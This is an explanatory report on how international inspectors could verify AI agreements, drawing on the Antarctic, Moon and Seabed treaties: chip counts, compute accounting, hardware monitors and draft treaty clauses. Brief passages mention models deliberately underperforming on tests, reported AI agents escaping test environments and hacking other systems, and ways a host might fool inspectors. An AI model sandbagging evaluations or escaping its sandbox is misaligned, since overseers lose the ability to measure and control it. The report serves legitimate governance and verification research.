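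For this kind of visit, a data centre is fairly similar to an Antarctic station. Australian inspectors went through South Korea's Jang Bogo station in a single morning in January 2020, with no known harm to South Korea's security. A chip count would reveal somewhat more, because a rival would learn how much computing power the country could use in a crisis. Armed forces might refuse to disclose where all their chips were, since an enemy could attack those sites. An inspector who saw the guard posts and power supply would also learn how a saboteur might get in.

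Inspectors can count only the chips they can reach. To account for the rest, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, which is practical because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips. If factory records showed that a country had received a million chips but inspectors found only 950,000, its government would have to explain the missing 50,000. Inspectors would also know the most computing power the country could be hiding, unless it had smuggled chips in or made them secretly.

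### Finding out what the chips are doing

To rule out a large training run, inspectors would need records of how the operator had used its chips. They could leave some jobs unidentified if they showed that the unexplained chip time was too little for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which can provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the smallest banned training run takes 20 million chip-hours, the operator has to account for about 91 percent of the total to rule one out. But if a company could split the run among ten such data centres, their operators would together have to account for more than 99 percent. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites, perhaps with only 5,000 chips.

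Computing records are far more sensitive than a chip count. Daley explains that they could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its training. A cloud company's records might also identify its customers.

Even short reports on total chip use might, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and information about hiring. The rival could also keep the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI.

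Inspectors can test a model by sending it questions, without seeing its weights. This may be enough to find out whether it can, for example, help someone break into a computer network, but the inspectors might also discover how to get around its safeguards. A company that wanted to pass could give them a weaker model than the one it used, so they would need proof that they had tested the right one.

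Handing over the weights and code would be the most direct proof, but it would also put the host at by far the greatest risk. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a thief could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. Even a fairly ordinary AI system costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Harack and colleagues, and whoever stole the weights would get the trained model for almost nothing. The code would also help a rival train its next model. Inspectors with close access to a company's computers might also notice security flaws that their government could exploit later.

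### Why a data centre is not an Antarctic station

Governments run nearly all Antarctic stations, so a government that signs a treaty can usually let inspectors in. But private companies own many of the leading AI laboratories and data centres. One building may involve a landlord, a cloud company, an AI developer and thousands of customers, each with its own secrets and contracts.

Domestic law also limits what a government can promise on a company's behalf. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the government to get a search warrant if an owner refused to admit inspectors. A routine visit to a declared plant required only an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection required a criminal warrant, which a judge grants only with probable cause to suspect a crime. American data centres would probably need similar rules, which could delay any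 visit that the owner opposed. International inspectors do regularly visit private chemical plants, however, so private ownership does not make inspection impossible.

The evidence is also different, because anyone with the right password can delete a file in seconds or send a copy abroad. Even a few hours' warning could therefore be too much. Even if inspectors found a banned model and watched the staff delete it, they could not be sure that no other copy existed. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data.

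Digital records do have one advantage, because an operator can make any later changes detectable. It does this with a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from a file. The code does not reveal the file's contents, but any change to the file would produce a different code. If an operator gave inspectors a commitment to each day's records, it could not secretly rewrite them a month later, though it could have falsified them before making the commitment.

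Unlike an Antarctic station, a data centre may also lawfully serve a bank, a university and an intelligence agency at the same time, on the same kind of chip. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would be less risky. Such separation would do less to protect military work that runs on rented chips in a commercial data centre.

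### Can inspectors check without seeing everything?

Managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows, would be the easiest protection to introduce. For a chip count, the host could cover screens, escort the inspectors and require inspectors to leave their phones outside. For a model, Harack and colleagues discuss letting experts examine code and data inside a tightly controlled facility. The experts could be allowed to take out only a conclusion, but they would still remember what they had read, so managed access is better suited to counting chips than to reading code.

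Hardware could reduce the need for human inspection. A chip could show roughly where it was by replying to signals from servers in several countries. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This would confirm the chip's region without revealing which building it was in. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

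New features built into chips would also take years to spread, and might need help from manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Rivals would worry about hidden functions, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate monitoring devices, for example on the cables that connect the chips. These could use older, simpler technology, which rival governments could inspect or even manufacture together.

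Another option is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Training a large model across many such groups would require the chips to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a customer is about six kilobytes. The slow connection would let the answers through but make large-scale training impractical.

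Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep watching them, but would not need to read any code. The method would be less effective if researchers found ways to train models while exchanging much less data.

The most ambitious proposal is a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together. Both the Oxford and MIRI studies discuss versions of it. To check a company's records, it could work like this:

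1. The company gives inspectors cryptographic commitments to its code, data and results as it does the work.
2. The inspectors later pick a random sample of jobs.
3. The company sends the files for those jobs to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
4. Computers there check the files against the commitments and run the jobs again.
5. The inspectors learn whether the results matched and whether the work followed the rules, but do not see the files.

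In the earlier example, a banned training run disguised as other work would take up about 9 percent of one data centre's records. If each sample covered the same amount of chip time, 30 random samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including part of the run. If the company spread the run over ten data centres, inspectors would need about 320 samples for the same chance. This assumes that running a job again always exposes a false record, which is optimistic because the same training step can give slightly different results on different chips.

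Governments could also use the neutral data centre to test models. The inspectors would bring tests the company had not seen, the company would bring its weights, and a commitment would show that these were the weights it normally used. Neither side would have to show the other what it had brought.

This plan would put some of both countries' most valuable secrets in one place, making it a target for intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues list protection against extremely sophisticated attacks among the problems that still need research.

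Daley thinks any such system should have "filterability", meaning that it should separate the fact inspectors need from everything else and let the host check what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture whether this would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

Protecting secrets can also slow inspection. A company might agree to release its records only after several months, when they would be less useful to a competitor. But by then the company could have finished a banned model and copied it, so inspectors would discover the violation too late to stop it.

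### What could start now, and what needs work?

According to both studies, governments could begin with physical checks but do not yet have a reliable way to verify what happens on the chips.

| Goal | Possible now or soon | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| **Locate chips** | Visits, chip counts and cameras | Chips that securely report their own location |
| **Rule out a large training run** | Records of chip use; slower connections between groups of chips | Monitoring devices that resist tampering; a neutral data centre |
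| **Confirm model tests** | Basic ways to show that the right model took the test | Protection against attacks by states; better tests |

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing if they introduced them today, but could after five years of serious effort, if they choose to make it. They expect verification of AI-controlled weapons to remain limited even then. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

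Estimates for individual devices are more encouraging. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring equipment separate from the chips might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Nobody has yet had to defend either system against a determined government, so the shorter estimate is probably a best case.

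The studies disagree about how much inspectors could learn from a company's staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of violation. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful when the stakes are high, because a government could keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation, or give secret work only to people it trusted. Their caution seems justified for a military project, but a commercial laboratory would find it harder to keep everyone quiet because its employees often change jobs.

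Inspectors could test the right model under perfect security and miss a dangerous ability because the tests are too weak. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, notes that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments would have to accept more intrusive visits if they wanted an agreement soon, and would probably have to wait until the verification hardware was ready if they wanted to keep inspectors away from their secrets.

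### Who can already look inside AI companies?

Some outsiders already have access to AI companies in late 2026, but none of them inspects on behalf of a rival state.

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

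Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Because both companies are American, these investigations would be the closest thing so far to foreign inspection of an AI laboratory. But the Commission has this power because the companies want to sell in Europe, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the Commission could not use it to inspect a Chinese or American military laboratory.

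In the United States, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous.

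The evaluators would be constantly present, like the American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. But they would work for the host country's own government, so Beijing would have little reason to accept their word. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Two competing bills would have independent organisations do the testing. The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

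Companies have also voluntarily given access to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. For a review published in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. This is a form of managed access, because a reviewer who has seen the secrets can tell readers whether they matter without revealing them.

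METR has criticised a company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

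For the October review, METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public version would not have known this.

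## Which features of the three treaties could an AI agreement use?

An AI agreement could use most features of the three treaties, though few would work unchanged. Advance notification and routine visits carry over best. The Seabed Treaty's sequence of watching, asking and then inspecting would need deadlines. The Antarctic Treaty allows free access to any site at any time, which the United States and China would probably not accept at home.

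One draft treaty already puts several of these features into legal language. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, but a milder agreement could borrow its inspection clauses.

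### Declaring data centres in advance

In Antarctica, advance notification gives inspectors a declaration to compare with what they find, though governments don't always file one. Scher and colleagues would require much more detail. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to register every group of connected AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. MIRI also suggests a less demanding first step, in which the two countries would tell each other about major training runs beforehand.

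A declaration can't reveal what a state leaves out, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, relied on states' own reports and had no formal inspections, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

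Outsiders could check part of an AI register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But it traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Rivals might therefore learn a lot from an honest register, which is also why armed forces might resist it.

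### Arriving with or without notice

Surprise has helped make Antarctic inspections credible, even though inspectors usually give notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that data centre visits, including unannounced ones, are possible now, but that they are labour-intensive and cannot replace continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. These would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

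Giving the host a few days' notice would do little harm to a chip count. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which weigh more than 160 tonnes in total, so a host would struggle to remove them under satellite observation. Visits with advance notice, like those the Outer Space Treaty provides for on the Moon, could therefore work if the host could not keep postponing them. They would not work for checking computing records, because staff could delete the records before the inspectors arrived.

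Scher and colleagues avoid this problem at declared sites by making inspection continuous, with resident inspectors, cameras, and sensors on the power supply and network. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but the drafters concede that other parties might find the arrangement unfair.

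A limit on the number of visits could also reassure hosts. Without one, a rival could easily send inspectors to a data centre near an airport every week. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes yearly quotas and advance notice for inspecting satellites. The MIRI draft would permit up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

### Watching, asking, then inspecting

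The Seabed Treaty's sequence of steps let rivals reach an agreement without opening their installations. The AI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues adds deadlines. A state with a question about compliance would get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. If still concerned, it could ask the proposed treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles as they left, though this would not stop anyone from sending files out through a cable.

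The timetable has a serious gap, because the Council would have to agree by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself, much as a state suspected under the Seabed Treaty can refuse one. Article X of a related draft, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of the Council approve an inspection. Article III gives that Council 15 members, so the accused country could not block an inspection alone. In both versions, the host would still have to approve the inspectors, and a hostile government could use that power to delay inspections.

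The first step, observation, also needs protection. The MIRI draft would forbid states from interfering with one another's satellites and other national technical means, or deliberately hiding activities from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in two-party treaties and consider them novel for an AI treaty with many members. But Scher and colleagues point out that the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has many members but has never come into force, contains similar language.

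The United States and China took a small step towards consultation in September 2026 when, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Either country could use it to ask about a suspicious data centre, but an incident channel does not by itself oblige the other to answer questions about compliance.

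### Reciprocity and published reports

The Soviet Union accepted the right to visit Moon stations partly because it was reciprocal. An AI agreement between the United States and China would almost certainly need reciprocity too, but equal numbers of visits would not expose the two countries equally. American companies own far more of the advanced chips, while outsiders may know less about what Chinese laboratories keep secret.

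Reciprocity can also end a whole inspection system, as Wasil and colleagues describe in the case of New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections paused during the pandemic, and Russia halted them in August 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. That June, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring cameras and sensors to keep running during a dispute, though a determined host could still disconnect them.

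Published reports let countries that cannot afford an Antarctic expedition learn what inspectors saw. Inspectors of data centres could publish the date of a visit, whether the chip count matched the register and whether the host had restricted access, while keeping serial numbers and floor plans confidential. The MIRI draft is less open, because its inspectors would pass only relevant findings to the Council, while the United States and China would receive everything the treaty's technical staff collected. Smaller members would have to trust the larger ones, as they do under the Seabed Treaty.

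### Making visits routine

An AI agreement could start as Antarctic inspections did, with a visit to an ally. British inspectors might first count the chips at one American commercial data centre, and the United States and China might then each open one site to the other. MIRI similarly wants the two countries to test verification methods together before any binding limits take effect.

Practice visits would show how long a count takes, what the host needs to cover and which equipment inspectors may bring. They would not be evidence of compliance, because each country would choose a site with little to hide.

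Staffing would be harder for more technical checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, several times what nuclear and chemical inspectors earn. Technicians can count chips, but an inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for people who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

### One undeclared building under three rules

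Suppose states A and B have each declared every data centre with more than 10,000 H100s, a number of chips that draws about 10 megawatts. B's satellites then find an undeclared building in A with a large substation and cooling towers. B estimates that the building uses 30 megawatts day and night, enough for about 30,000 H100s.

The steady power use may have an innocent explanation, since some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. The cooling towers are more suspicious, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one. B cannot check the electricity bills without A's help.

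**Under an Antarctic-style rule**, B's inspectors go to the gate without telling A beforehand which building they want to see. They must first pass A's border controls, so a surprise inspection probably requires inspectors who already live in the country. Once inside, they can quickly tell AI chips from specialised Bitcoin-mining machines. If they find 30,000 AI chips, A has broken its promise to declare them, whatever the chips were computing, so the inspectors don't need to read any files. If A refuses entry, B can't count the chips but can report a clear breach.

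**Under a Moon-style rule**, B gives five days' notice. A replies that electricians are rewiring the building and suggests next month. Nothing in the rule limits such postponements, and if B has ever turned A's inspectors away, A can cite reciprocity and refuse. In the meantime, B watches for lorries taking equipment away. A cannot easily remove 3,750 servers unseen, but it can erase everything stored on them. If the visit takes place, B can still count the chips, but it may never learn what they were used for.

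**Under a Seabed-style rule**, B keeps watching and asks A to explain. A says the building is a cryptocurrency mine and sends photographs. B is not convinced, so it alerts the other parties and asks for a visit, which A declines. B can then go to the UN Security Council, where A has a veto if it is the United States or China. The Seabed Treaty's exception for objects that nobody claims would not help B, because the building stands on A's territory.

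How much these delays matter depends on what the agreement bans. The MIRI draft bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At the speed assumed in the draft, 30,000 H100s would pass that limit in about nine hours, before even a 24-hour deadline expired. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. The same chips would then need about 13 months, so B could lose a month to postponements and still expose the run before it finished. A higher limit gives inspectors more time, but it also lets states train more powerful models legally.

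Combining the three rules would probably work better than using any one alone. A would first get five days to explain, which might settle an innocent case without a visit. If B still had doubts, its inspectors could enter within a day, and A would have no vote on the visit.

### Where the current proposals fit

Several recent proposals combine these features in different ways:

| Proposal | Main check | When foreign inspectors go in | Closest model |
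|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | Chip register and permanent monitoring | Always present at declared sites; elsewhere only with US and Chinese consent | Antarctic at declared sites, Seabed elsewhere |
| **Andersson Sundén and colleagues** | Worldwide monitoring network | On routine visits, at a state's request or after an automatic alert | Seabed observation with Antarctic access behind it |
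| **Chennery and colleagues** | Governments overseeing laboratories | Later, once an international inspectorate exists | None of the three |
| **Krawec** | Public information and voluntary reports | Not in the near term | Antarctic advance notification |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with a network that would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. They favour automatic triggers, so B would not need to persuade anyone that the 30-megawatt building was suspicious. But the network would need electricity data that A controls, and cryptocurrency mines could set off many false alarms.

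The number of large data centres looks manageable for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the IAEA already covers more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. But companies have built many more data centres since 2023, and the same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with direct oversight of laboratories by governments, while states prepare an international inspectorate. Government oversight could begin soon, but their data do not support it very directly, because the two-party arrangements they studied were between states that inspected each other, not between a government and its own companies.

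Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, starts with even less intrusive steps. She compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. The most feasible is a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping records, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. Confidential hardware inventories rank low for now because they need an international body with the power to demand them. She attributes the IAEA's strength to comparing what states report with what inspectors find and what outside sources show. A public database would provide only the information from outside sources.

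Chinese and Western researchers are also working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning general goals into specific claims that the other side can check, such as "this building holds 10,000 chips" rather than "this laboratory develops AI safely".

### Would governments open something that mattered?

Sceptics can fairly object that governments opened Antarctica and the Moon because they had little to lose there. AI, by contrast, is central to economic and military power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access and verification could undermine US-Chinese talks on AI safety, because the two countries are also competing over chips, talent and military uses.

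The Seabed treaty is the closest of the three precedents to inspecting data centres, because the United States had secrets to protect on the seabed, and it supports the case of those sceptical about AI verification. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States also rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about companies' proprietary information.

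Differences in the technology weaken the comparison further. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would sometimes have to judge whether a model's ability was dangerous, not just whether a banned substance was present. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so quickly that rules for it would need constant revision.

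These objections are strong against opening a whole AI laboratory but weaker against checking one limited fact. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will refuse inspections that expose valuable secrets, which implies they may accept checks that expose few. The monitoring at the gate of the Soviet missile factory was narrow in this way, and a chip count could be too. Baker argues that, with preparation, hardware checks on large-scale AI development would mostly raise problems that nuclear arms control has already solved.

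Some Chinese experts also think narrow checks are possible. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs would let inspectors check more than the number of chips, although nobody has yet shown that they can cover everything a large data centre does.

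Chip counts would still miss hidden sites, and smaller sites are much easier to hide. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A hidden group of 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about 12 days, but would need more than 30 years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ operations. Chip counts are therefore most useful while dangerous models need large data centres, but better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability.
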